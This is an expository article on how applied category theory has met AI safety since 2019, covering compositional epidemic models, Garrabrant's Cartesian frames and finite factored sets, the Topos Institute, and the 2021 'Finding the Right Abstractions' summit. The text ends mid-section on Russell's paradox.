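# Applied category theory in AI safety since 2019: research, institutions and funding

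## What applied category theory is, and what agent foundations wanted from mathematics

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Mathematicians developed it in the 1940s to carry ideas from one area of mathematics to another. Applied category theory uses it to model systems outside pure mathematics, such as circuits, databases and epidemics. Since 2019 some applied category theorists have turned to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The first point of contact was agent foundations, a small field whose researchers try to work out what agency, goals and beliefs are, hoping that clear answers will make advanced AI safer. The largest point of contact is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of formal models and proofs for AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

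### Two diagrams that share a stock

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Whenever one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Composing a chain of arrows gives the same result however you group the arrows, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with another. These are the only requirements, so the objects and arrows can be anything that meets them.

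Epidemiologists, for example, often draw an outbreak as a stock-and-flow diagram. Boxes (stocks) represent numbers of people, thick arrows (flows) show people moving from one box to another, and thin arrows (links) show which stocks determine the rate of each flow. Suppose one team draws infection as a flow from a stock S of susceptible people to a stock I of infected people, at the rate βSI, where β measures how easily the disease spreads. A second team draws recovery as a flow from the same stock I to a stock R of recovered people, at the rate γI.

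The two teams want to combine their diagrams into one model. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the mathematics for doing this. Each team marks certain stocks as its diagram's interface, where other diagrams may attach. A diagram with an interface is an open system. The infection team marks S on the left and I on the right; the recovery team marks I on the left and R on the right. Composing the diagrams merges the two copies of I into one stock, which gives the familiar chain from S through I to R.

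In this category, the objects are the interfaces (finite sets of labels for stocks) and the arrows are whole open diagrams. This is easy to get wrong because the diagrams also contain arrows. *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, a *Quanta Magazine* column (Wolchover, 2026), describes the stocks as the objects and the flows as the arrows, which is a reasonable first picture but a different construction. Composition is associative, meaning that bracketing doesn't matter, only if diagrams that differ just in the names of their parts count as the same.

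Diagrams can also sit side by side without being connected, like outbreaks in two towns with no travel between them. A monoidal category is a category with this second way of combining things and rules that keep it consistent with the first. Its arrows can be drawn as string diagrams, in which each open system is a box, each interface is a bundle of wires, and joining the wires means composing the systems. These drawings have an exact meaning and can be used for calculation.

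So far these are only pictures. To simulate an outbreak one needs differential equations, and here the functor comes in. A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition. Baez and colleagues built one that sends every open stock-and-flow diagram to an open system of differential equations. For each stock, the rule adds up the flows in and subtracts the flows out:

| | dS/dt | dI/dt | dR/dt |
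|---|---|---|---|
| Infection alone | −βSI | βSI | |
| Recovery alone | | −γI | γI |
| Glued at I | −βSI | βSI − γI | γI |

One can glue the diagrams first and read off the third row, or translate each diagram separately and add the contributions at the shared stock. Both methods give the same answer, and there is a proof that they do so for every pair of diagrams that fit together. The field calls a method compositional when it computes facts about the whole from facts about the parts and how they connect.

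With existing software, modellers who wanted to combine two stock-and-flow models had to pass data files between them or build a third model by hand. The standard tools also interpreted every diagram as differential equations, whereas a separate functor can in principle interpret the same diagram differently, for example as a random process. The team's package, StockFlow, glues together diagrams with any number of interfaces. To demonstrate it, the team built a COVID-19 model from three pieces, one for symptomatic infection and hospital care, one for vaccination, and one for infection without symptoms. It was a simplified version of a model that Saskatchewan had used for daily reporting during the pandemic.

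### Where composition fails

The equations in the table compose, but the answers to many questions about them do not. For example, the number of infected people rises in the infection diagram alone and falls in the recovery diagram alone. Knowing only these two directions is not enough to predict what happens in the glued model, where the number rises as long as S is larger than γ/β and falls afterwards.

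Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, the textbook that introduced many people to the field, call surprises of this kind generative effects, and open with one about contagion. Two local authorities each record which people have been in contact. An official wants to know whether a chain of contact links an infected person to a vulnerable one. In the first authority's records the infected person has met a third party; in the second's, that third party has met the vulnerable person. Each authority, asked separately, truthfully answers no. Pool the raw records and the answer is yes. If Φ(A) is the answer from records A, and A ∨ B stands for the pooled records, then

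Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B) ≤ Φ(A ∨ B),

with "no" counted as less than "yes". The inequality always holds, and a generative effect is a case in which the two sides differ. The only repair is a more detailed observation, one that keeps track of the third party.

Safety engineers know that two controllers can each hold a machine steady but make it oscillate when connected, so a system can lack a property that each of its parts has. Writing a system as a string diagram does not make its safety compositional. Someone still has to find a property, usually a stronger and more detailed one, that still holds when the parts are combined. Jules Hedges, a category theorist at the University of Strathclyde, thinks the effort is worthwhile but calls compositionality "extremely delicate" in a passage reproduced in Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018).

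### The community around 2019

People had applied category theory to computer science and quantum physics for years before anyone organised a field under that name. The organising happened quickly. A school and then a workshop met in Leiden from 23 April to 4 May 2018, and the Lorentz Center's *Applied Category Theory* programme included "Cognition and AI" among its four special tracks. On 6 May Baez (2018), a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, announced *Compositionality*, a journal free to readers and authors, which published its first issue in December 2019. By October, in *Applied Category Theory 2019*, Baez (2018) was advertising an annual conference with a school attached.

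That conference met in Oxford from 15 to 19 July 2019. Baez and Coecke (2020), in *Proceedings Applied Category Theory 2019*, counted 70 submissions and about 150 participants. The Adjoint School followed from 22 to 26 July. Students and recent PhDs worked in small groups, each under a senior researcher, and spent months reading and presenting papers online before they met. David Spivak, then at MIT, offered a project on systems that adapt and change themselves to persist, from animals to football teams; according to the University of Oxford's *ACT 2019* (2019), he did not expect to finish it. His project was about as close as the programme came to agent foundations. The sixteen papers in the proceedings cover topics including power grids, question answering and game theory, and none mentions AI safety in its title.

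Cambridge University Press published Fong and Spivak's textbook in print in 2019, in the same month as the Oxford conference. The book had circulated online since 2018. Its last chapter begins with a section titled "How can we prove our machine is safe?", which treats this as an engineering question about machines with a known design. A reader from AI safety would still have recognised the ambition to prove a machine safe.

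Fong and Spivak then founded the Topos Institute, a nonprofit based in Berkeley with a small office in Oxford. They incorporated it in October 2019, and its official first day was in January 2021. Fong later told FreakTakes, a newsletter about research organisations, that university departments reward individuals and want breadth, so founding Topos was the only way to work daily with the best people in his own field. He added that universities are poor at maintaining software for long. In *Welcome to the Topos Blog*, Fong (2021) gave a broader purpose, writing that better abstractions for interconnected systems would help people build systems that are "safe, inclusive, robust, and just".

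The institute had ties to AI safety from the start. Its founding board included Ed Kmett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where much of agent foundations began. Topos Institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021) lists $1.6 million in funding, part of it from the US Air Force's research office and part from philanthropies that also fund AI safety work, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It also lists mathematical models of agency among the first research themes.

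### What agent foundations was asking

The standard theory of rational choice treats the agent as separate from its world. The environment responds as a function of the agent's action, and the agent prefers whichever action leads to the best outcome. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), both at MIRI, surveyed the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it acts on, as any real AI system is. They described the survey as informal, and it is mostly a list of obstacles.

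A health agency that forecasts the epidemic above already meets several of them. When it publishes a frightening forecast, people stay at home, β falls, and the forecast turns out wrong. Its staff are also part of the stock S. To predict the outbreak properly, the agency would have to model itself, including the model it is building.

If no boundary separates an agent from its environment, the agent isn't given a function from actions to outcomes. Its decision is one more event in the world, and if it knew its own program well enough, it could work out what it will do. It is then unclear what it means for the agent to ask "what would happen if I did something else?", because the supposition contradicts something it can prove.

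Textbook Bayesian learning assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true description of the world. An agent that is smaller than its world and contained in it cannot hold such a description. It has to use coarse models that leave most things out, so a theory of such agents has to include an account of which omissions are harmless. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent is itself made of parts, which others can modify and which may work against each other.

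Abstraction is the problem of which details can be left out without harm. It matters for safety because people want to know whether an AI system's concepts match their own. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, describes the aim as a theory of how concepts form and when one system's concepts translate into another's. Such a theory might let people inspect what an AI system is thinking about, or find the part of it that represents a goal and substitute a better one.

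These concerns persist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still explicitly treats the agent as part of the universe it predicts. The motive is practical, since learning agents that share a world are part of one another's environments, and treating an agent as separate from its surroundings misdescribes that situation.

### Why the two groups looked to each other, and the objection

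An open system is a part of the world with a marked boundary, and category theorists had an exact account of how such systems join. Agent foundations researchers had an obvious reason to look at this account, because they could not say where an agent stops. Category theory matched their questions about abstraction even more closely. Suppose a finer epidemic model separates the recovered from the dead, and a coarser one groups them together as "removed". For the second to be a legitimate simplification of the first, Baez and colleagues require the rate of the merged flow to equal the sum of the rates of the flows it replaces. Agent foundations researchers wanted a similar test for world models in general.

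Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), the announcement of a joint meeting, argues that safety researchers felt a need for new abstractions and category theorists had tools for making them. This argument has a gap, because epidemic modellers decide which stocks form the interface, whereas in embedded agency nobody has specified the interface, and finding it is most of the problem. A theory of how parts connect helps only after someone has identified the parts or found a way to treat the choice of parts as a mathematical object, as Scott Garrabrant tried to do with Cartesian frames.

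A more general objection, nearly as old as category theory itself, is that the theory gives new names to what people already know. In a review for crystallographers of the textbook *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*, Stöger (2021) recalls that mathematicians half-jokingly called the theory "abstract nonsense". The epidemic example partly supports the objection. Epidemiologists have written equations like those in the table for about a century, and the functor returns exactly the equations they would have written. It adds a proof that gluing is safe, and software built on that proof. Sympathetic readers claim little more for the theory. Myers (2019), a category theorist who also reviewed the book, describes the theory as a framework for reasoning about applications.

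Whether a framework is worth the effort depends on who uses it, and use so far has been modest. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) recounts that the StockFlow team began with a different formalism, Petri nets, until public health modellers pointed out that their colleagues mostly use stock-and-flow diagrams. In *Emergent effects and contextual behaviours in categorical systems theory*, Hedges (2022) repeated his conclusion from two years earlier that realising the field's promised benefits "is still hard". In March 2026 Wolchover found that StockFlow had not yet spread among epidemiologists, though the Canadian modeller Nathaniel Osgood, who co-wrote it, teaches it to his students.

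The objection is harder to settle in agent foundations. An epidemiologist can compare the categorical model with equations that everyone accepts and see whether anything was lost or gained, but no such equations exist for agents. A good definition might therefore be very valuable even if it led to no new theorems at first, but people could also mistake an elegant restatement of the confusion for a good definition.

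## Cartesian frames: a categorical account of agency from inside AI safety

Some alignment researchers taught themselves category theory before any category theorist helped them. In early 2020 John Wentworth, who works on the abstraction problem, posted an introduction called "Category Theory Without the Baggage" on LessWrong, a forum where agent foundations researchers publish much of their work. He had given up on the subject a couple of times and blamed textbooks for relying on examples from pure mathematics. One of his own examples is a map of flights, where airports are the objects, routes are the arrows, and two routes count as the same arrow if they join the same airports at the same total cost.

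Wentworth used category theory to describe when a simplified model is faithful. A pot of water, for example, can be described molecule by molecule or by average temperature and flow in small cells of space. You can stir the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then stir the summary. If both orders give the same result for stirring, heating and everything else you might do to the pot, you can safely reason with the summary. Category theorists call a family of translations that fit together in this way a natural transformation. Some commenters who knew the theory thought Wentworth had discarded too much of it. He admitted that he had not yet seen a compelling answer to what one gains by using it.

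Later that year, Scott Garrabrant, who had co-written the MIRI survey of embedded agency, published a sequence of twelve posts that used the theory more ambitiously, to describe agents whose boundaries can move.

### A table with a movable boundary

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), the slides for a talk about the sequence, starts from a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set open to the environment, and · is a function from A × E to W. If the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e, the resulting world is a·e. The frame is therefore a table of worlds, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

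This resembles an ordinary decision table, including the clean separation of agent from surroundings that the survey had criticized, but a frame starts from a set of worlds and then divides them between an agent and everything else. The same worlds can be divided in many ways, so a company, its sales department and a single assistant can each be the agent in a different frame. Garrabrant could then study how the frames relate to one another without deciding which boundary is the real one.

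His running example is a walker who may or may not carry an umbrella. There are four worlds, written with u or n for umbrella or none and r or s for rain or sun:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry | ur | us |
| do not carry | nr | ns |

An event is a set of worlds. The walker can ensure an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside it. She controls the event if she can do both. Carrying the umbrella is the event {ur, us}. She controls it because one row lies entirely inside it and the other entirely outside.

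Staying dry is the event {ur, us, ns}. Every world in the row "carry" is in this event, so she can ensure that she stays dry. She cannot prevent it, because that would require a row containing only nr, the one wet world, and leaving the umbrella at home gets her wet only if it rains. Staying dry is therefore ensurable but not controllable.

Garrabrant defines observation through choice as well. An agent observes an event S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that produces the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever the result is outside S. In the table above the walker does not observe rain, because no row matches "carry" in the rain and "do not carry" in the sun. If she can look out of the window before deciding, she has two more options:

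| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry | ur | us |
| do not carry | nr | ns |
| carry only if it rains | ur | ns |
| carry only if it is sunny | nr | us |

Now she can take the rain entry from any row and the sun entry from any other, and the result is again a row of the table. Rain, the event {ur, nr}, has become observable. The effect on her other powers is less obvious:

| Event | Without seeing the weather | Seeing the weather |
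|---|---|---|
| She carries the umbrella: {ur, us} | controllable | controllable |
| She stays dry: {ur, us, ns} | ensurable only | ensurable only |
| She gets wet: {nr} | preventable only | preventable only |
| She carries it exactly when it rains: {ur, ns} | none of these | controllable |
| It rains: {ur, nr} | none of these | observable |

She could already make sure she stayed dry by carrying the umbrella every day. Looking out of the window lets her leave it at home on dry days, but gives her no new power over whether she gets wet.

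### Why nobody observes what they control

In every frame whose environment has at least one option, no event is both controllable and observable. Suppose the walker observes an event S, and some column e has entries both inside and outside S. Then she has an option a₀ whose result in e is outside S and an option a₁ whose result in e is inside S. Because she observes S, she also has an option that copies a₀ if S holds and a₁ if it does not. If that option puts the world in S in column e, it copies a₀, so the world is outside S. If it puts the world outside S, it copies a₁, so the world is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so every column must lie wholly inside or wholly outside an observable event. But a controllable event has one row wholly inside it and another wholly outside it, so every column has entries both inside and outside the event, and the event cannot be observable.

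This is a simple version of a puzzle from embedded agency. An agent that could foresee its own decision and still decide freely could adopt the policy of doing the opposite, so no such agent can exist in a Cartesian frame.

The result also hints at a direction of time, since what an agent can observe has to be settled before what it can still control. Garrabrant made this exact for agents that make several decisions. He starts with a frame for the whole process and moves the agent's earlier decisions into the environment one at a time, producing a sequence of frames that each describe the agent from a later moment onward. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in the series, states that the set of controllable events can only shrink along this sequence, while the set of observable events can only grow. By her third move, a chess player no longer controls her first two, but she can now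 respond to the moves her opponent has made.

The definitions give odd results in extreme cases. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor strikes before the walker is born and every row gives the same world, m. She now controls nothing, because she cannot prevent any event that includes m or ensure any event that excludes it. Yet by the definition she observes whether the meteor strikes, because all her options agree in that column and any combined policy is trivially available. A bystander with only one option observes everything for the same reason. "Observe" here means that the agent could act differently in the two cases, and it involves no knowledge or perception.

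### Arrows between frames

Nothing so far needs category theory, which enters when one compares frames. An arrow from a frame C = (A, E, ·) to a frame D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions. One, g, sends each of C's agent options forward to one of D's. The other, h, sends each of D's environment options back to one of C's. They must satisfy

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

for every a in A and f in F. In words, C's agent can stand in for D's agent and deal with D's environment, and both ways of computing the resulting world agree. If an arrow from C to D exists, D's agent is in this sense at least as strong as C's.

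An arrow from the first umbrella table to the second sends each row and column to the one with the same label. There is no arrow back, because the row "carry only if it rains" contains only the worlds ur and ns, and every row in the smaller table has an entry that is neither. So the walker who sees the weather is strictly stronger than the one who does not.

A Cartesian frame is exactly a Chu space, a structure that generalises matrices and ordered sets and is closely tied to linear logic. Mathematicians already knew the category that frames and their arrows form, so Garrabrant could use its existing operations but had to work out what they meant for agents. For example, swapping a frame's rows and columns exchanges the agent with its environment, which turns every fact about agents into a fact about environments.

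Another inherited operation is the product. For example, one frame could describe a walker who lives where it always rains, with the single column "rain", and another a walker who lives where it is always sunny. In their product, the agent picks an option for each place and the environment picks the place. The result is the second umbrella table, so an agent that sees the weather is the product of two agents that each face only one kind of weather.

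The sum does the reverse, letting its agent use any option of either agent while its environment must fix a response to each. Garrabrant (2020) claimed in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that the sum controls exactly what at least one of its parts controls, but the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample that needed only two worlds. In the umbrella example, if one walker always carries an umbrella and another never does, neither controls whether there is an umbrella. Their sum does, because its agent can choose between them. That a reader could refute the claim in a comment is a point in the method's favour, since few informal claims about agency are precise enough for that.

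The sets in the umbrella example can also be defined using arrows. Let 1_S be the frame with a single row and a column for each world in S, where each column's entry is its world. An arrow from 1_S to C picks out a row of C and matches each entry in it to a world in S. Such an arrow therefore exists exactly when C's agent can ensure S, and *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* redefines ensurability this way.

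### Agents inside agents

Standard game theory has no good way to say that one player is part of another, and this was the gap Garrabrant most wanted to fill. Suppose Ann and Ben walk together under one umbrella, which either may bring, and the worlds record only the weather and whether there is an umbrella. The couple's frame is the first umbrella table, in which they control whether there is an umbrella. In Ann's own frame, Ben's choice is part of the environment, so she can ensure that there is an umbrella but cannot ensure that there is none, since Ben may bring one.

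*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which introduces the framework to philosophers, defines a subagent as the agent of a game whose outcomes are another agent's options. In one example, Ann and Ben play a game whose outcome is what they do as a couple, and this combines with the weather to determine the final result. A team member like Ann is a multiplicative subagent, because the team's options are combinations of its members' options. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options, like a driver who has promised herself not to take the country road. The paper's main theorem is that these two relations account for every case, because if C is a subagent of D, then D can first give up some of its options and then split into a team that includes C.

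A second definition uses only arrows. Let ⊥ be the frame whose agent picks the world and whose environment has nothing to decide. Then C is a subagent of D if every arrow from C to ⊥ factors through D, that is, equals an arrow from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Each arrow from C to ⊥ corresponds to one of C's columns, so the condition is roughly that, whatever C's environment does, C affects the world only through D. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant called this definition rather opaque but very short. He had defended it partly by showing that it agrees with definitions people find more natural.

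This version gives a two-line proof that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, because one factorisation can be pasted onto the other. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues prove their main theorem with the more concrete definitions and leave most of the category theory to an appendix. The results about control and observation require only rows and columns. Category theory provided the right notion of comparison, led to operations worth trying, and shortened some proofs. It is harder to identify a conclusion about agents that could not have been reached by working patiently with matrices.

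"Cartesian Frames" expresses the hope that the theory will help with questions about groups. Social choice theory, for example, studies how to combine people's preferences over a fixed list of alternatives, whereas in a Cartesian frame the group can have options that no member has. The paper also raises the questions of how well a group agent can act when some of its subagents do not share its values, and which subagents are most important to keep aligned. Both are AI safety questions, but the paper does not answer them, and the framework does not currently represent the values needed to do so.

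### More detail and less

The framework handles abstraction with a function p that sends each detailed world in W to a coarser world in V, replacing every entry w in a frame's table with p(w). This replacement is a functor, so it maps the arrows between frames as well as the frames themselves. Therefore, if D's agent is at least as strong as C's in the detailed description, it remains so in the coarse one.

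Suppose we care only whether the walker ends up wet or dry. The first umbrella table becomes

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry | dry | dry |
| do not carry | wet | dry |

In the second table, "carry only if it rains" has the same entries as "carry", and "carry only if it is sunny" has the same entries as "do not carry". Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they match once duplicate rows and columns are merged. By that standard, the two walkers are now the same agent. In their own example, a person choosing snacks likes apples and oranges equally. Once the worlds record only how much she enjoys the snack, they can merge the columns that differ only in which fruit is available.

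The philosophers' interest in Cartesian frames comes from a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised. People decide with a simplified picture of their situation, and Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in the simplified picture is still the best in the full one. Cartesian frames give a precise way to move between the two pictures, but they do not provide that guarantee.

Adding detail to the worlds can also make rain unobservable. Suppose they record whether the walker looked out of the window. On a rainy day, "carry only if it rains" then leads to a world in which she looked, while plain "carry" leads to one in which she did not. The entries no longer match, so no row combines the two plain options exactly, and rain stops being observable even though she can see it. Whether an agent observes something therefore depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Garrabrant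 thought a theory of agency should capture this dependence, and he may well be right. But someone then has to choose the level of detail at which the agent's observations look sensible, and the theory was supposed to help with that abstraction problem.

A reader of the first post raised a related worry. If every pair of choices leads to a different world, as in the first umbrella table, the frame does little more than record who chose what. The structure is more interesting when different pairs lead to the same world. But the known laws of physics do not merge different histories in this way at the smallest scale, so W has to be somebody's model of the physical world rather than the physical world in full detail.

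### What the frames leave out

A Cartesian frame describes the options open to an agent but not which one it will choose. Garrabrant and colleagues listed probability as the main addition still needed. Without a probability for each column, one cannot state within the framework that an agent maximises expected utility. They thought utility would be easier to add.

Logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one could in principle prove, is a deeper difficulty. A frame presupposes a set of possible worlds, but an agent that has not finished a calculation must consider some answers that are not true in any possible world. A Cartesian frame cannot represent those answers. This is a central gap, because the survey of embedded agency emphasized agents that are too small to work out all the consequences of what they know.

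The theory also takes free choice as given. Its definition lets you treat the atmosphere as an agent whose options are to trap sunlight or let it escape. So the framework cannot determine whether a neural network contains an agent, or where. It helps someone who has already decided to treat part of the world as an agent and wants to compare that decision with others.

Garrabrant was unsure how much this kind of research would reduce the risk from AI. He told AXRP that he sometimes thought it would not be useful and that he should do something else. At other times he looked at more practical proposals, such as building an AI system that optimises only for the near future, and found he could not say what they meant without a better account of time and of the agent's boundaries.

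### Finite factored sets

By the end of 2020 Garrabrant had decided that the frames still assumed too much. They started with a function from A × E to W, which he thought should follow from something else. Writing the function's domain as a product assumes that the agent's choice and the environment's choice can vary independently. He wanted to know what makes two things independently variable, and in 2021 he published his answer, the theory of finite factored sets.

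A partition of a set divides it into non-overlapping parts, and can be thought of as a question whose possible answers are the parts. A factorisation is a collection of such questions, called factors, each with more than one possible answer, for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. The 32 strings of five bits, for example, factor into "what is the first bit?", "what is the second bit?" and so on. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and one question comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. For example, "what is the first bit?" comes before "do the first two bits match?"

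This definition makes it possible to infer an order from data. Suppose each card in a large pile carries a 0 or a 1 and is either blue or green, and call a card grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Suppose also that number and colour are statistically independent, while number and grueness are correlated. Any two of the three properties determine the third, so the history of number lies within the combined histories of colour and grueness. If the independence is no coincidence, number and colour share no history, so the history of number must lie entirely within that of grueness. Number therefore comes before grueness, and by the same argument so does colour. The best-known method for inferring causes from statistics, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, starts from a given list of variables. Given only number and grueness, it could not determine which came first. Garrabrant hoped that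 a similar test might eventually help researchers who study neural networks, where individual neurons may be about as unnatural a set of concepts as grue.

The new setting improved the treatment of time and causality but somewhat weakened the account of agents. In it, C is a subagent of D if, once you know D's choices, you learn nothing more about the world from C's. This condition stays the same when C and the world are swapped, which is strange for a condition about agents, and Garrabrant conceded that the translation may have lost something. He told AXRP that he felt more confused about how to define agents than before.

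Garrabrant had also stopped presenting his work as category theory. When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, complained that much of the new theory could be category theory, Garrabrant agreed and said he had already worked out a lot of that version. But he trusted his taste in category theory less, and when he worked in it he kept changing the definitions instead of finishing. Sets and partitions were also easier for his readers, and they gave him an outside check on whether the idea was new. He counted the factorisations of a set of each size and found that the resulting sequence was missing from an online encyclopedia of some 300,000 sequences. He offered the categorical version as a project for anyone who wanted it.

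## The 2021 summit of category theorists and AI safety researchers

In May 2021 Garrabrant presented finite factored sets to people who could have taken up that project, at an online summit called "Finding the Right Abstractions". He had organised it with David Spivak of the Topos Institute and Andrew Critch, who works on the risks of advanced AI. The summit grew out of conversations between MIRI and Topos.

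The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports projects to improve humanity's long-run prospects. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka (2020) announced $52,000 for Topos to hold a summit where leading applied category theorists would "engage with human flourishing experts". Alignment researchers had told him that parts of category theory helped with certain technical problems, and he thought well of Spivak's record in research and teaching. This grant almost certainly paid for the 2021 meeting, although *Cultivating Strategies* (Spivak 2021), the slides for Spivak's talk there, gives the amount as $50,000.

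The category theorist Joseph Hirsh, who attended as the official recorder, wrote in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that the organisers wanted to bring the two communities together around existential risk and human flourishing, give each a better sense of how the other thinks, and identify possible collaborations. Participants met on six mornings, California time, over three weeks on Gather, a video-calling site where people move figures around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. There were at most three lectures a day, each lasting 20 or 40 minutes. One small group kept talking for more than five hours after the last lecture. Before the summit, participants could watch introductions to category theory and a conversation about where it might help with AI safety. The conversation was between Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, and David Dalrymple,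 who now directs Safeguarded AI.

### The lectures

Twelve of the fourteen lectures fall into four groups:

| Subject | Lectures |
|---|---|
| Agency | Spivak on strategies; Toby St Clere Smithe on how systems that perceive and act combine; Kristjan Korjus on automated negotiation |
| Abstraction | John Wentworth on information at a distance; Garrabrant on finite factored sets; Stuart Armstrong on models that leave much undefined |
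| Open systems | John Baez on diagrams of connected processes; Sophie Libkind on two ways in which systems interact |
| Logic and truth | David Jaz Myers on three kinds of realism; Owen Cotton-Barratt on truthful AI; Evan Patterson on categorical logic; Valeria de Paiva on problems and solutions |

The other two were Critch, who asked what philosophy we want automated decision-makers to have and how long we have to decide, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who spoke about the geometry of statistical models.

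Wentworth proposed a definition. Imagine a room with 100 identical lamps, each on or off, and a meter in the corridor that registers only the total brightness. You could predict the meter's reading from the state of every lamp, which is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The number of lamps that are on, one of 101 possibilities, would serve just as well. If X is the state of all the lamps, Y the reading and f(X) the number that are on, then

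P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

For Wentworth, a good abstraction is a summary, like f, that keeps the information a system carries about things far away and drops the rest. "Far away" means many steps away in a network of variables that influence one another. An electrician replacing one broken lamp in the room is nearby, so she needs more detail. Wentworth argued that alien minds with similar data would probably arrive at most of the abstractions people use every day. If he is right, an AI system's concepts might match ours without anyone arranging it. His definition needs a network whose variables somebody has already chosen, and Garrabrant had developed finite factored sets to avoid starting from such a list.

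Spivak offered no definition, and wrote on one of his slides that he would be done if he knew what the title of his talk meant mathematically. He criticised the usual picture of an agent as something that maximises utility, a number attached to each possible outcome. That picture requires the possible outcomes to be specified first, and Spivak thought that people build up this space of outcomes themselves, through contact with parents, village and world. He suggested that an agent is better described as a bundle of strategies for using up available energy, along with the work of collecting, refining and copying those strategies. Genes record some of them and learned skills record others. He admitted that he could not yet explain what drives the process.

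He did have some mathematics for the parts, the theory of polynomial functors, which can describe interfaces that change. An eye that can distinguish n scenes when open, and can't distinguish any when shut, has the interface yⁿ + y. Each term represents a position the eye can take, and the exponent is the number of possible inputs the eye can receive in that position.

Korjus, from the company Pactum AI, described a commercial system that negotiates with a large firm's suppliers and customers. The firm specifies the space of possible contracts and a value for each, and the system makes counteroffers that differ as much as possible while being worth the same to the firm. This relies on exactly what Spivak had criticised, but his objection matters little here because a person has supplied the space. It is more serious for an AI system that acts in the open world, where nobody can list the outcomes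 in advance.

Libkind asked how to tell where one thing stops and another begins. Some systems interact like machines, with the output of one feeding the input of another, as when a thermostat signals to a boiler. Others share a resource that each of them changes, like two fleets fishing the same stock. She presented a framework that models both kinds of interaction together, and conjectured that a "thing" is a system that interacts with other things mostly in the machine-like way. Work on embedded agency had left the agent's boundary unspecified, and her conjecture proposes a way to find it, though testing it would require a measure of "mostly".

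De Paiva reached a structure similar to Cartesian frames through logic. In 1932 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov interpreted a branch of logic as a theory of problems. One can write a problem as a table, with instances as rows, candidate solutions as columns, and entries recording whether each solution works for each instance. Such a table is a Cartesian frame with only two worlds, yes and no. In the Dialectica construction, on which de Paiva is an authority, the arrows between tables are looser than Garrabrant's because they require only an implication where his require an equation. She thought the similarity suggested a good way to think about systems of many agents.

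### Questions answered with questions

In conversations around the lectures, Hirsh noticed that when a safety researcher posed a question or suggested an approach, someone, often a category theorist, would respond by taking apart the concept it relied on.

He paraphrased one exchange in which a safety researcher wanted to build truthful AI and asked how to define truth. A category theorist replied that every model adds things to the world that aren't there, and asked what truth is in that case. The researcher objected that some models, such as a flat earth, are wrong. The category theorist agreed that some models are better than others but maintained that none is true. The researcher then asked how anyone could work on the problem while holding on to that paradox, since the word "truth" made sense in the cases that mattered.

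Another researcher who spoke of controlling AI was asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Spivak has the same question on his slides, where he also wrote that he did not want to control AI but to "align with that which creates us both". For him, at least, the question expressed a real doubt about control as a goal.

Hirsh sided philosophically with the category theorists, but he could see that being heckled like this was frustrating for people working on important problems. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he didn't hear the category theorists explicitly try to move from questioning concepts to providing tools. His evidence is limited because he was one listener, he reported "abstractions" of what people said, and the organisers had asked him to leave room for private conversations. Still, he was a category theorist writing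 for Topos and criticising the side he agreed with, and I see no reason for him to have invented the complaint.

Myers's lectures distinguished three ways of relating models to reality, which bear on the argument about truth. In fixed realism there is one model, and what it describes is what exists. In covariant realism there are many equivalent models, and what is real is whatever stays the same when translating between them. For example, two surveyors who measure from different starting points give a tree different coordinates but agree on its distance from the next tree. In local realism the models are not equivalent, and the theory includes rules for handling their disagreements. The mathematical structure for this is a sheaf, which assigns descriptions to regions and specifies how to compare them where the regions overlap.

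If 24 towns are spaced around the equator, each with its clock an hour ahead of its western neighbour's, any two neighbours can agree on how to convert one clock to the other. But the conversions around the full circle add up to 24 hours, so no assignment of dates and times can satisfy all of them, and the world needs a date line. Cohomology is the branch of mathematics that detects such inconsistencies, which can't be found by checking each pair of neighbours separately.

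This structure lets one ask whether several partial models fit together and, if not, what prevents it. That question is more useful than "what even is truth?" Answering it would not fully satisfy the safety researcher, though, because models can fit together perfectly and still be false.

### Replacing an assumption with structure

Hirsh took his remedy from the history of mathematics. He argued that when a concept produces paradoxes, mathematicians stop assuming it applies universally and instead use a structure that serves the same purpose.

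Russell's paradox is his clearest example. If every property defines a set, there is a set R of all sets that are not members of themselves, and R is a member of itself exactly when it is not. The standard repair allows a property only to select members from a set A that one already has:

R_A = {x ∈ A : x ∉ x}.

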